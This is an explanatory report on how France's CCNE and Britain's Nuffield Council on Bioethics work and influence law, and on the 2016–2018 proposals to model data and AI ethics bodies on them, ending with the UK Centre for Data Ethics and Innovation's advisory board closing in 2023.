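# National bioethics councils as models for AI ethics bodies: France's CCNE and Britain's Nuffield Council

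## How the French and British bioethics councils work, and what they have changed

A national bioethics council is a standing body, with members from several disciplines, that advises a country on ethical questions raised by biology and medicine but usually has no power to make decisions. France set up a public council, the Comité consultatif national d'éthique (CCNE), in 1983. Britain has no state committee, but a charity founded the nearest equivalent, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in 1991. Between 2016 and 2018, politicians, companies and foundations in the two countries cited both bodies as models for new ones that would advise on data and artificial intelligence.

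The idea of such councils grew out of medical scandals. The University of Birmingham's *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems (Part 1)*, a short history by researchers who study ethics advice to governments, traces it to the crimes of doctors under the Nazi regime and the codes that followed the Nuremberg trials. The United States set up its first national commission in 1974, after the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left African American men in Alabama untreated for syphilis for forty years. In 2005 UNESCO recommended that every member state establish an independent, multidisciplinary and pluralist committee. In *Public Bioethics and the Virtues of National Ethics Committees* (2016), Jonathan Montgomery, a professor of health care law who then chaired the Nuffield Council, reported that members from 83 countries were by then attending the committees' global summit. He added that the apparent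 consensus hides large differences, since the American commission was then part of the executive, the CCNE informs the work of the legislature, and the Nuffield Council is not part of the state.

### The French committee

President François Mitterrand created the CCNE by decree in February 1983, a year after the birth of the first French baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. At the committee's first meeting that December, he told its members that science often moves faster than people do and that three groups were waiting for help: citizens looking for guidance, researchers and doctors who felt alone with the consequences of their work, and public authorities that needed advice. The committee published its first opinion (*avis*) in 1984, on the use of tissue from dead human embryos and fetuses. Each opinion is a numbered text with the committee's analysis and recommendations. The CCNE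 had issued 146 by the end of 2024 and reached number 153 in December 2026.

The CCNE once depended on a decree, which is easy to repeal. Parliament has since written the council's existence and duties into the Public Health Code, so a minister alone cannot abolish it.

The CCNE's *Rapport d’activité 2023-2024* describes a council of a president and 45 unpaid members, with parity required between women and men. Five members come from the main philosophical and religious traditions. Nineteen are chosen for their competence and interest in ethics, including members of parliament and of the highest courts. Fifteen come from research and health care and are proposed by bodies such as the national research agencies and the academies of science and medicine. The last six represent associations, including those for patients and families, a group that parliament added in 2021. Members do not answer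 to the authority that proposed them, and they file declarations of interests and assets with the state's transparency watchdog.

The president of the Republic appoints the committee's president after parliament gives its view. The immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy has held the post through several renewals. On 4 December 2026 the Élysée announced that Emmanuel Macron intended to appoint the neurobiologist Hervé Chneiweiss. Gènéthique's *Hervé Chneiweiss, prochain président du CCNE* (2026) described the choice as one of continuity.

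CCNE members serve three-year terms, renewable once, and half the seats turn over every eighteen months. Each round of appointments takes months and requires several approvals. In a 2026 record of the Assemblée nationale, rapporteurs of the parliamentary science office complained that the committee's activity stalls in the meantime and called for a return to four-year terms. The full committee is supposed to meet monthly, but by its own figures it met six times in 2023 and eight times in 2024, with five stopgap "president's meetings" while seats were empty.

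The CCNE takes up questions by referral or self-referral. A referral is a request for an opinion from the president of the Republic, the president of either chamber of parliament, a minister, a university, or a public body or recognised foundation working in research or health. In a self-referral, the committee takes up a question that one of its own members or an ordinary citizen has raised. The CCNE regards self-referral as one of the guarantees of its independence, since otherwise a government could prevent it from considering a subject by not asking.

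At the CCNE, a technical section of twelve members checks that each incoming question falls within the committee's field. With the president, it then decides whether the question needs a letter, a short reply drafted by a few members with relevant expertise, or a working group. A working group hears outside experts and associations, chosen to reflect the range of views, and writes a draft. The technical section decides when the draft is ready for the full committee, which needs half its members present to adopt it. The president may call a vote, decided by a majority of those present, and members who disagree may record their dissent. If the meeting does not agree, the draft goes back for amendment.

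The CCNE has a small budget. In 2023 the French state gave it about €1.15 million, roughly half for staff, and that sum also covered the pilot digital ethics committee the CCNE was then sponsoring. At the end of 2024 its secretariat had eleven people.

The CCNE differs from most councils in its role in lawmaking. France regulates embryo research, assisted reproduction, organ donation and genetic testing through bioethics laws, which parliament passed in 1994 and revised in 2004, 2011 and 2021. Since 2011, any reform in this field has had to follow a national public debate, the *États généraux de la bioéthique*. The CCNE organises the debate and reports on it to the parliamentary science office. If no reform is planned, it must still hold the debate at least once every five years, and since 2021 it has also had to run smaller public debates every year.

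### The British council

In Britain the same pressures produced a different result because ministers did not want a committee. In a 2013 abstract for the history of science congress iCHSTM, the historian Duncan Wilson describes how bioethicists and prominent doctors backed a national body during the 1980s, while politicians objected that it would obstruct research and politicise ethics. The government also had an alternative. A temporary inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock reported on fertility treatment and embryo research in 1984, and parliament followed it in 1990 with a law that created a specialised regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). This dealt with the most urgent controversy, but no one was responsible for handling later ones.

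The supporters of a national committee turned to private money. In 1991 the trustees of the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds research and education, established the Council to identify, examine and report on ethical questions raised by biological and medical research. Its original terms of reference included responding to and anticipating "public concern". Montgomery sees in this a fear that the public would reject medical advances, which suggests the Council's purpose was not wholly neutral at the start. Since 1994, according to UKRI's *The Nuffield Council on Bioethics*, the Foundation has shared the cost with the Medical Research Council, a public funder, and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The Nuffield Council's members include clinicians, nurses, lawyers, philosophers, scientists, educators and theologians.

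The Council chooses its own subjects. For a major report, it appoints a working party that includes people from outside the Council. The working party issues a call for evidence, meets specialists and people affected by the question, and drafts the report over a year or two. Outside reviewers comment on the draft before the Council approves it. Most reports make recommendations to particular bodies, which have no duty to reply. The Council follows up on its recommendations through meetings and workshops.

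Montgomery has given the fullest account of how such a body can have influence. He distinguishes authority that comes from a position from authority that comes from relationships. The Council has no authority of the first kind, because it has no constitutional right to address the government on bioethics and no guaranteed channel to it. It has had to build the second kind on its reputation, which he thinks depends on three habits. The first is independence in choosing subjects and reaching conclusions. The second is courage, meaning a readiness to criticise national policy and to tell the public that it is wrong if reason supports this. The third is practical engagement, meaning learning why officials hold their present position and writing in terms they already use.

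Montgomery acknowledges that the Medical Research Council and Wellcome fund research into the technologies the Council examines, so without visible independence it could be accused of giving "false assurance" about them. An evaluation the Council commissioned in 2015 found that people who dealt with it thought its work had a quiet, slow influence. One policy maker said it sometimes wrote recommendations as if it had the authority of a parliamentary select committee. Neither source is independent, since Montgomery was the sitting chair and the Council paid for the evaluation. Wilson is more critical, arguing that the independence from government that members celebrated left their policy recommendations with little effect.

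The CCNE depends on its reputation too, even though it has legal duties and sits near the prime minister's offices. The law secures it a hearing, but that is worth little if no one respects what it says. In its statement of method, the council says it can contribute usefully only if society, and political decision-makers in particular, trust it.

Montgomery gave his account in August 2016 in testimony to the US Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, which closed in January 2017 when Barack Obama left office. Obama had dismissed George W. Bush's council in 2009, and Bush had let Bill Clinton's commission expire in 2001.

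### What changed in the law

There is little evidence on whether this advice changes policy. The University of Birmingham researchers found little on who gives governments ethical advice and even less on its effects. But individual cases can be traced, and four of them show different degrees of influence.

The clearest French case is the bioethics law of 2021. In Opinion 126, of June 2017, the CCNE supported opening assisted reproduction to female couples and single women. Opinion 129, of September 2018, set out its proposals for the whole revision. Deputies preparing the new law heard Delfraissy the same afternoon, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. The first article of the 2021 law opened access by making a "parental project" the purpose of assisted reproduction, which had previously been limited to remedying infertility or preventing the transmission of a grave disease. The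 CCNE counts this among the opinions with an undeniable impact. But Macron had already supported the reform in his 2017 campaign, and the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, published its own study of the options in the summer of 2018. The CCNE's opinion made an intended reform easier to defend, but it would be hard to show that the opinion caused the reform.

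Stem cell research is a better test of the CCNE's influence, because few voters or party leaders had a position on it. Until 2021, French law put research on human embryos and research on embryonic stem cells under one system of authorisation. The CCNE proposed separating them, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Comité national d’éthique appelle à faire bouger la loi* reported at the time. The 2021 law did so, keeping the authorisation requirement for embryo research but requiring only a declaration for work on embryonic stem cells. The committee was partly passing on specialists' views, since the same newspaper noted that its proposals matched what specialists in the field were already asking for. Parliament also adopted only some of the committee's proposals. Opinion 129 favoured letting a widow use embryos that the couple had stored and offering genetic screening before conception to anyone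 who wanted it, but the law kept both prohibitions.

Opinion 139, on the end of life, had its main effect on the political agenda. It set the terms of the debate, but politicians decided the timing and the text of the bill. In September 2022 the CCNE concluded that active assistance in dying could be provided ethically, under strict conditions and together with better palliative care; eight members attached a reservation. A citizens' convention followed, then more than 600 regional debates in 2023 and 2024, and then a government bill, on which a special committee of deputies heard the CCNE in April 2024. The CCNE calls its opinion the starting point of this national reflection, but Macron had already promised a citizens' convention during his re-election campaign, and he announced it on the day the opinion came out. The Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), the state's assembly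 of unions, employers and associations, ran the convention with the CCNE and the national centre for palliative care as partners. The bill fell when Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale in June 2024, and deputies did not pass a successor at first reading until May 2025.

The Nuffield Council's best-known case is mitochondrial donation. A child inherits mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, from the mother. The technique replaces a mother's faulty mitochondria with those in a donor's egg to prevent the child from inheriting certain serious diseases. The child also carries a small amount of the donor's DNA. In June 2012 a working party of the Council concluded that families could ethically use the technique if research showed it to be acceptably safe and effective. In February 2015 parliament approved regulations that made Britain the first country to provide for the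 technique in law. Montgomery cites this as a decision on which the Council's work was "directly and obviously influential".

The order of events fits his claim, but several other bodies were also working toward the change. Parliament had amended the fertility law in 2008 so that ministers could permit the technique later by regulation. The HFEA convened an expert panel, which reviewed the science three times between 2011 and 2014, and ran a public consultation. The health department held another on the draft regulations. The Council contributed an ethical argument, published before ministers had to decide, on matters outside the scientific panel's remit, such as the significance of a child's link to the egg donor. That probably made the vote easier to win, but nobody can say that it would have failed otherwise. The case also illustrates the problem with the Council's funders, because Wellcome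 was paying for the Newcastle research centre that was developing the technique.

These cases fit the CCNE's own explanation of its successes, which is that its opinions matter most when they can contribute to a national debate and inform members of parliament who are about to write a law. The French system creates these opportunities on a timetable, while the Nuffield Council has to wait for one or help to create it.

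### The 2026 États généraux

In the first half of 2026, the CCNE ran its second debate under the 2011 law, after one in 2018. The committee chose the themes, which included genomic medicine, procreation, organ transplants, artificial intelligence in health, climate, prevention, and health in the overseas territories. A network of regional ethics centres that works with the CCNE ran discussions across the country. The CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* reports 330 events with about 20,000 participants, 118 national hearings, and scientific seminars that drew more than 1,000 experts.

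Because the people who attend evening meetings on bioethics are not representative of the French population, the committee also worked with a panel of 30 citizens chosen by lot. According to the CESE's *États généraux de la bioéthique* (2026), the panel deliberated over three sessions and delivered its conclusions in April on how to regulate genetic tests and what "appropriate care" should mean in a health system with limited resources.

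The CCNE published the record of the debate separately from its own conclusions. The *Rapport de synthèse* (June 2026) reports what participants said, and Delfraissy states in the foreword that it is not an official position of the full committee. Deputies on the social affairs committee questioned him about it on 24 June, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 93* (2026). The CCNE published its own conclusions in December as Opinion 153, on bioethical questions for future generations, which it offers as a "compass" for the next bioethics law. The opinion's two main directions are the traditional work of questioning scientific progress, including who will have access to it, and the study of what affects health outside medicine, such as climate, food, digital tools and money. On the second, the CCNE calls for prevention strategies in which France has so far invested little.

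That second direction is very different from the committee's work on embryos and organ donors. Parliament made it possible in 2021 by extending the CCNE's remit to the health effects of progress in any other field. It is uncertain whether lawmakers will treat a bioethics opinion as guidance on food or environmental policy, and there is no precedent in earlier revisions of the law.

### Criticisms of ethics councils

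The most common complaint is that governments can ignore the councils' advice, and sometimes the law explicitly lets them. Since April 2024, a French health minister who wants to restrict visits to hospitals and care homes in a health emergency has had to ask the CCNE for a reasoned opinion first, but may disregard it, even if it is negative. The committee replies that it can publish the opinion, so the public will know if a minister overrides it. It also points to opinions that had little influence at first but gained it later, such as those on migrants' health and on ageing. More fundamentally, a council with binding powers would be taking decisions that belong to elected politicians. Still, claims of delayed influence are hard to disprove, and more than ten years passed between the CCNE's creation and the first laws that drew on its opinions.

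Ministers may also use a council to endorse a decision they have already taken, or to delay one they fear. In France, François Hollande's government was under pressure in 2013 to open assisted reproduction to female couples and chose to wait for the CCNE's opinion. The committee delivered it in June 2017, a month after Hollande had left office. Self-referral and the five-year rule for the États généraux allow discussion even when a government would rather avoid it, but they cannot make the government legislate. Official timetables also slip. The law of August 2021 called for parliament's science office, OPECST, to evaluate it within four years, but OPECST's *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2026) came out in June 2026. A council can best answer the charge that it merely endorses ministers' decisions by pointing to times it has opposed them. The Nuffield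 Council says that it has criticised national policy, which is easier because ministers do not appoint its members. However, its dependence on research funders exposes it to suspicion about their influence.

The objection that experts displace democratic debate is the most serious of the three, because a council's moral conclusions get their weight from its competence, and competence in genetics or law does not make a person's values better than anyone else's. The CCNE also has an interest of its own here. In the subtitle of *La bioéthique de demain*, the legal scholars Bourdaire-Mignot and Gründler (2018) summed up the direction of Opinion 129 as a stronger CCNE and less obstructive laws. The committee answers that France has deliberately refused to leave these questions to experts alone, and cites the États généraux as proof. This is a fair answer as far as attendance goes, but the committee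 picks the themes and writes both the summary and the final opinion, and in 2026 the citizens drawn by lot worked on two questions out of a much longer list.

Montgomery told the panel that interviewed him for the chair in 2011 that the Council had neglected public engagement. Five years later, after a video competition for young people and work with poets, he said the Council still had no explanation of how engagement connected with its ethical reasoning. He did not think it should follow opinion polls, since respecting people can mean telling them they are mistaken and explaining why.

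## The proposals to copy the councils for data and AI, 2016 to 2018

Explicit comparisons with a standing bioethics council date from October 2017 to March 2018. In 2016 and early 2017, British politicians and academies cited other models in their recommendations, or none. *The big data dilemma* (2016), a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, proposed a new ethics body but did not suggest modelling it on the Nuffield Council. Jonathan Montgomery had given evidence to the inquiry, and the report quoted the Council's written argument that people who hand over data about themselves cannot foresee how others will link and re-use it, so their consent at the time cannot protect all their interests.

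### From a Council of Data Ethics to a stewardship body

In February 2016 the committee recommended that ministers establish a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The council would deal with conflicts between privacy, security and public benefit. The precedent that came up in the hearings was a US council on the ethics of big data. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, mentioned it and wondered whether Britain needed something similar.

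Ministers accepted the recommendation in April. In their reply, which the Science and Technology Committee published, they promised to "consider how" to set up what they now called a Council for Data Science Ethics. *Cabinet Office backs calls for clearer ethics framework on big data* (Robertson, 2016) reported that techUK, a trade group representing more than 900 technology companies, welcomed the news. Neither the MPs nor the ministers suggested modelling the new council on a bioethics council.

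Geoff Mulgan, then chief executive of the innovation foundation Nesta, wanted something stronger. His paper *A machine intelligence commission for the UK*, which began as a talk that same February, argued for a public institution that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology. He cited human fertilisation, biotechnology and energy as fields that had earned public trust, and genetically modified crops and personal health data as fields where distrust had held back progress. A body that inspects is closer to Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, than to the Nuffield Council.

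In its October 2016 report on robotics and AI, the Science and Technology Committee asked for a second body, a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also based at the Turing Institute. The commission would establish principles for the technology and advise the government on any regulation it needed. Its members would include lawyers, philosophers, social scientists, computer scientists and engineers, as well as people from industry, campaign groups and the public. That is much like the membership of a bioethics council, but the MPs did not make the comparison. The bioethical precedent in their evidence was Mary Warnock's inquiry into fertility treatment, which was a temporary inquiry rather than a permanent advisory council. Four research groups, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had called for a "Warnock-Style"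 commission.

Tech Monitor reported that the Turing Institute wrote to the committee offering to take a leading role. That December, the government responded by pointing to studies already under way at two national academies, the Royal Society and the British Academy.

The academies reported in June 2017. According to the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), they wanted an independent body to "steward" the whole system of data governance. The body would anticipate problems, set standards and propose solutions where interests conflicted, while existing regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office would stay in place. The academies did not cite a bioethics council when they announced the plan.

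The Conservatives made a similar promise in their manifesto for the election that month. *A first look at the Manifestos*, by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, quotes their pledge to create an "expert Data Use and Ethics Commission" to advise regulators and parliament. The pledge did not mention bioethics either. The Institute for Government (2017) counted it as part of the parties' welcome but partial recognition of citizens' digital rights. When Baroness Harding asked in the House of Lords on 10 July what plans ministers had for the commission, Lord Ashton began by restating the government's commitment to a sound ethical framework (Hansard, 2017).

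### Industry suggests a Nuffield Council for AI

Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the technology industry group techUK, was the first to propose copying the Nuffield Council. He had served on the academies' working group. In October 2017, at a fringe event of the Conservative party conference attended by the digital minister Matt Hancock, he suggested a similar institution to inform and drive public debate about data and AI. He wanted it to give academics, businesses and policymakers impartial expert information on norms and standards.

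In a post on its website, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics called the suggestion "flattering" but said that its remit covered only developments related to biology, while data and AI were used much more widely. It said it would monitor AI in its own field, and it expected a new advisory structure to come from the academies and their partners, including the Nuffield Foundation. It was also encouraged by the source of the idea, which it took as a sign that industry would welcome independent advice and perhaps even governance.

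The Council was less impressed by the research unit on ethics and society that Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind had just opened. The unit had outside fellows, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to criticise and guide its research. The Council thought it would be a useful source of knowledge, but that a body inside the company could not be independent enough to build public confidence. It also worried that the public would be left out. In a 2015 report on health data, it had warned that projects which ignore people's preferences and values may fail to win their confidence, and it saw DeepMind's troubled collaboration with the Royal Free hospital in London as a clear example.

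On 16 October the academies held a seminar on what a stewardship body should do first. The summary, published as part of the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use*, records the view that an independent body the Nuffield Foundation was then planning "could be modelled on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics". Participants also praised the HFEA for steering a debate about IVF that could have ended in a backlash.

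The fertility regulator, the HFEA, remained a popular comparison. In their response to the government's 2018 consultation on its new data ethics centre, the British Academy and Royal Society wrote that there was "no blueprint" for such a body. Their list of organisations it might learn from, which they described as illustrative, included the HFEA and the Financial Conduct Authority but not the Nuffield Council. *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (2018), the report of the House of Lords committee on AI, has a box on the HFEA in its pages on the centre. Nesta said the centre put Mulgan's proposal into practice. So when people in Britain spoke of learning from bioethics, they often meant learning from a regulator that issues licences, which the Nuffield Council cannot do.

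### Gardam's Convention

Tim Gardam, the chief executive of the Nuffield Foundation, put forward the fullest British plan for a body like the Nuffield Council. In *Social well-being and data ethics* (Gardam, 2017), a speech to a techUK conference in December 2017, he proposed a Convention on Data Ethics and Artificial Intelligence. The Foundation had developed the idea with the Turing Institute, the two academies, the Royal Statistical Society, the Wellcome Trust, techUK, the Omidyar Network and the Nuffield Council itself.

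Ministers had announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the November budget, so Gardam had to explain why Britain needed another body. He argued that the subject was too large for one organisation and divided the work among three. The Information Commissioner's Office would regulate, and the CDEI would advise ministers, regulators and industry. The Convention would be independent of both, and free to look further ahead and consider questions that could not quickly lead to policy.

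The Convention would have 12 to 15 members, sitting as individuals rather than as representatives of their employers, under a chair with authority in the field. Gardam wanted expertise from data science, social science, law and philosophy, and experience from business, regulation, public policy and civil society. An executive of about ten people would support the members, who would choose the priorities and commission working parties. Members would lead these parties, but a wider range of contributors could take part. This is close to the Nuffield Council's method, but Gardam hoped for more varied results. Besides advice, a working party might produce good software or what he called "benevolent algorithms". He also considered a fellowship programme, which could place ethicists in technology companies or bring people who work with data into the Convention for a time.

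The Convention would deal with uses of data and AI that were lawful but might do widespread harm or good, destabilise social and democratic norms, or lead to developments with unknown consequences. Its guiding aim would be "human flourishing", a phrase Gardam took from the academies' report. He had heard that government lawyers found the phrase hard to put into legislation, and he thought this was a good reason for an independent body to keep it. He admitted that the plan for public engagement was unfinished. Public engagement was also the weakness Montgomery had found in the Nuffield Council. The Foundation launched the body in March 2018 as the £5 million Ada Lovelace Institute (techUK, 2018).

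### Villani's committee

The French plan came from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe had asked him to lead a six-month mission on AI strategy. *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, Villani's March 2018 report, recommended a national advisory committee on the ethics of digital technology and AI, modelled on the CCNE. Villani wanted the committee to be part of the state, whereas Gardam wanted to stay outside it.

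Villani copied the CCNE's rules on referral and self-referral for the new committee. The two committees would be separate, but they could study questions together where their fields overlap and issue joint opinions, for example on AI that processes health data, biohacking or transhumanism, the project of enhancing human beings through technology.

The committee's opinions would guide researchers and companies in their technical choices. Villani cited the example of a German commission on driverless cars, whose 2017 recommendations could help manufacturers decide how to program their vehicles. The committee would also advise the state on its own use of technology, including domestic surveillance, and on France's international position on autonomous weapons.

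Villani thought the CCNE model needed more public involvement. Members of the public and civil society could help set the agenda as well as join the discussions. He suggested repeating the citizens' committees of the États généraux and adding online consultations, opinion surveys and tools for people to organise their own debates. He also imagined the committee collecting, and perhaps certifying, the ethics charters that companies, unions and charities were then writing. Certification would be a new kind of work for a body modelled on the CCNE, because a committee that approves a company's charter takes some responsibility for how the company behaves.

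### The case for copying

The best argument for copying the councils is that they can consider a technology before the public becomes alarmed about it. Gardam quoted the hope, in the original minute proposing the Nuffield Council, that inquiry could "anticipate the application of new techniques" instead of following public anxiety about them. Several of the people making proposals contrasted IVF with genetically modified crops. Britain had dealt with the ethics of IVF early and then built a large field of research with public consent. The computer scientist Nick Jennings told the Science and Technology Committee that scientists had not engaged the public early or quickly enough about the crops.

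Gardam also valued the Council as a forum where leading researchers could open up their thinking to people from other disciplines and from civil society. He believed its influence rested on its independence and its "lack of any formal powers". The academies likewise advised against giving the government's centre regulatory powers, since these might discourage other organisations from engaging with it. But they supported putting the centre on a statutory footing and suggested that regulators might one day have a duty to consult it and take account of its recommendations.

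Gardam had an interest in judging the Council a success, because his foundation had created it and still helped to pay for it. His proposed Convention was to be free of "any vested interest", yet a trade association was one of the partners designing it, and Gardam insisted that the creators of the technology belonged at the centre of the debate. The Convention would need their knowledge, but depending on them would expose it to the suspicion that the Nuffield Council already faces over its research funders.

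His claim about powers also needs a qualification, which can be found in his own speech. The Council works alongside the HFEA and the Human Tissue Authority, which can license or forbid what it discusses. Its argument for mitochondrial donation mattered because researchers could not use the technique until parliament allowed it. The Convention would have considered practices that were already legal, so a company would have had no reason to delay a product while a working party deliberated.

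### How far AI resembles medicine

Gardam conceded that the analogy had limits. Ethics has always been a formal part of medical culture, he said, and new techniques mostly come from universities and research companies that are used to scrutiny. These techniques take a long time to reach the public, and few people have the power to put them into practice. Digital innovation involves far more actors and can move from idea to public use almost instantly. This is a serious difficulty for a council whose major reports take a year or two. Gardam proposed looking for problems close at hand rather than theorising about the distant future, but that would also require faster work than the Council's usual method allows.

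The point about numbers has weakened since 2017, at least for the most capable AI models. Only a small group of companies can afford to train them, so a council could find the right people to question. The point about speed remains as strong, because those companies can release a new model to millions of users in a day.

Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, made a broader case against the comparison in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and reviewers found them converging on principles much like the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Mittelstadt argued that this agreement hid deep political and moral disagreements, and that AI development lacks several of the supports medicine has for its principles.

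Doctors and patients share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interest first. AI developers mostly work for companies and owe no comparable duty to the people their systems affect. Doctors have also worked out what good conduct requires over a long professional history, while people come to AI from many disciplines without such a tradition. Hospitals and professional bodies have tested ways of turning principles into practice, including ethics review and training, but a developer told to make a system "fair" has few proven methods to follow. A doctor who behaves badly can face a malpractice suit or lose the right to practise, and Mittelstadt found no equally strong accountability for developers. This difference in accountability has narrowed somewhat since the European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024.

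An experiment gives some support to his doubts about professional codes. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), gave 63 students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas. They told some of them to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computing. The instruction had no observable effect on their decisions. The experiment tested only short-term exposure to a document, so it cannot show what years of training and enforcement would do.

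Mittelstadt's argument about principles also applies to national ethics councils. Although councils also examine particular techniques, hear evidence and recommend changes to particular laws, they rely on others to act on their recommendations. A bioethics council can address licensing authorities, medical colleges and hospital ethics committees, which have ways of making doctors and researchers comply. In 2018 a council for AI would have had far fewer such bodies to address. Mittelstadt's remedies included licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding companies responsible as well as individuals, which would provide some of the missing means of enforcement.

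Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, Nythamar de Oliveira and Diogo Massmann also compared bioethics with AI ethics in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They agreed that guidelines built on principles are not enough to govern the industry and called for major changes in how developers are trained and regulated. But they thought bioethics could help, because the law could draw on it to turn the contributions of AI ethics into explicit legal terms. In their view, the mistake is to borrow the principles of bioethics without the legal framework that developed around them.

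Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, defended principles in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022). She accepted that they work badly as a starting point for developers to derive design rules, but argued that their main value is their influence on the culture of the people who build AI. This bears on Gardam's concession about medical culture, because if public argument about principles can change a profession's habits, a council might help to create the ethical culture that AI lacks. Gardam's fellowships were an attempt to do this. Seger's reply is weaker against Mittelstadt's point about aims, since a developer with good habits may still work for a company that profits from ignoring them.

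The history of medicine gives her some support. The Tuskegee study took place in a profession that already had codes and oaths. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Three Things Digital Ethics Can Learn from Medical Ethics* (2019) that ethics committees, codes and respect for autonomy had been important to the development of medical ethics, and that the digital world should copy all three. Institutions like the ones the reformers wanted to build helped produce medicine's present standards, so the lack of such standards in AI in 2017 was a poor reason not to start building them. But courts, licensing bodies and research funders that could withhold money also helped produce medicine's standards.

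Villani's plan avoids part of this difficulty because a government can act on advice about its own decisions, even though programmers have no professional licence to lose. It could ask, for example, whether its police should use a surveillance system or what position to take on autonomous weapons. Advice to private companies is harder to make effective, and Gardam's Convention would have depended much more on such advice.

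## Britain's government centre and its independent institute, 2017 to 2026

Britain gained two bodies on the ethics of data and AI. The government announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the budget of November 2017, and the Nuffield Foundation launched the Ada Lovelace Institute in March 2018. The CDEI's advisory board closed in 2023, and in January 2025 the government divided the centre's remaining staff among other teams, while the institute continued to operate.

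### The CDEI's remit and first board

The budget described the CDEI as a "world-first advisory body" that would "lay the foundations for AI adoption", as quoted by CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk. Unlike the Nuffield Council, the CDEI had to encourage the use of a technology as well as examine it.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) published its *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Consultation* in June 2018. The department proposed that the centre find gaps in the regulation of data and AI, agree on good practice with those who use them, and advise the government on where it needed to act. The centre would not regulate, because ministers thought Britain already had a strong network of regulators. Ministers promised to put the centre on a statutory footing "as soon as possible" and called this critical to its independence and authority.

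More than 100 organisations and individuals replied. Some companies complained that the plan put too much emphasis on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that a centre with close links to industry might be unable to challenge unethical practice. Most respondents favoured a statutory footing, but they generally wanted the centre to try out its functions first. A few suggested that the law should let it request information.

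The government changed little in response. Under the terms in DCMS's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), published that November, the CDEI would begin as an advisory committee of the department, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair answered to the secretary of state and had to agree each year's work programme with the minister. The centre was to give independent and impartial advice, but it also had to consider Britain's attractiveness to investors in data-driven technology.

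The government promised to respond to the centre's substantive recommendations within six months, a concession the Nuffield Council has never had. The minister would also lay the centre's annual report before parliament.

Roger Taylor, founder of the healthcare data firm Dr Foster, chaired the first board. The appointments, which the UK government described as a coup, included Robert Winston, a doctor known for his work on fertility treatment. The board's first two subjects, already set by the chancellor's 2018 budget, were the use of data to shape what people see online and bias in decisions made with algorithms.

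### The statutory footing that never came

In its first strategy, the CDEI (2019) described itself as "led by an independent board of experts". The promise of legislation also had support outside the government. An inquiry into public standards, quoted in ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*, concluded that Britain needed no new AI regulator but that ministers were right to want an independent, statutory CDEI.

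Parliament never passed such a law, and by 2021 the board had a smaller role. The terms of reference in the CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021) made it a "non-statutory expert committee" that supported the centre's work. The board did not control the budget or give final approval to publications. Disputes that the centre's executives could not settle with the board went to a senior official in the department and, if necessary, to the minister.

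After 2021, the CDEI's outside experts had no right to approve what their body published, unlike members of the CCNE and the Nuffield Council. The centre's stated aim was now to "unlock the value of data" responsibly, mostly through projects with partner organisations.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, one of the most mature of these projects, gives public bodies a common way to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect people. Early take-up was poor. In 2023 a board member told The Record that central government had not adopted the standard extensively and that ministers had not promoted it in their white paper on AI (*British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*). The government later made the standard compulsory. It now sets out what departments must share about the algorithms they use, according to the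 Government Digital Service's *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026).

This is the CDEI's clearest practical success, and it shows both the advantage and the weakness of working inside government. Ministers could make the centre's work mandatory for every department without persuading anyone outside Whitehall. But they could also choose not to act on it, which is roughly what they did while the CDEI still had a board to argue for it.

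### The end of the advisory board

The board closed on 9 September 2023, two months before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government made no public announcement. It put a notice on the board's web page without alerting people who had subscribed to updates.

Former insiders told The Record that ministers had lost interest. By then the CDEI was serving its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, and a former senior official said of these ministers: "They weren't invested in what we were doing." The official recalled that staff had at first assumed the centre would leave government and become a statutory or arm's-length body. Instead, it had moved fully inside the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) earlier in 2023.

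Political attention had also shifted to dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, whereas the CDEI had concentrated on tools already in use. After the release of ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government had set up a Frontier AI Taskforce with £100 million to study these dangers. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor and the CDEI board's interim chair, said he had "strong suspicions" about the closure and that no one had discussed it with him beforehand.

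In a written answer, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), Viscount Camrose gave the government's simpler explanation, that members' fixed terms had ended in September 2023. He said the CDEI would continue its work and draw on a wider pool of experts from across the department.

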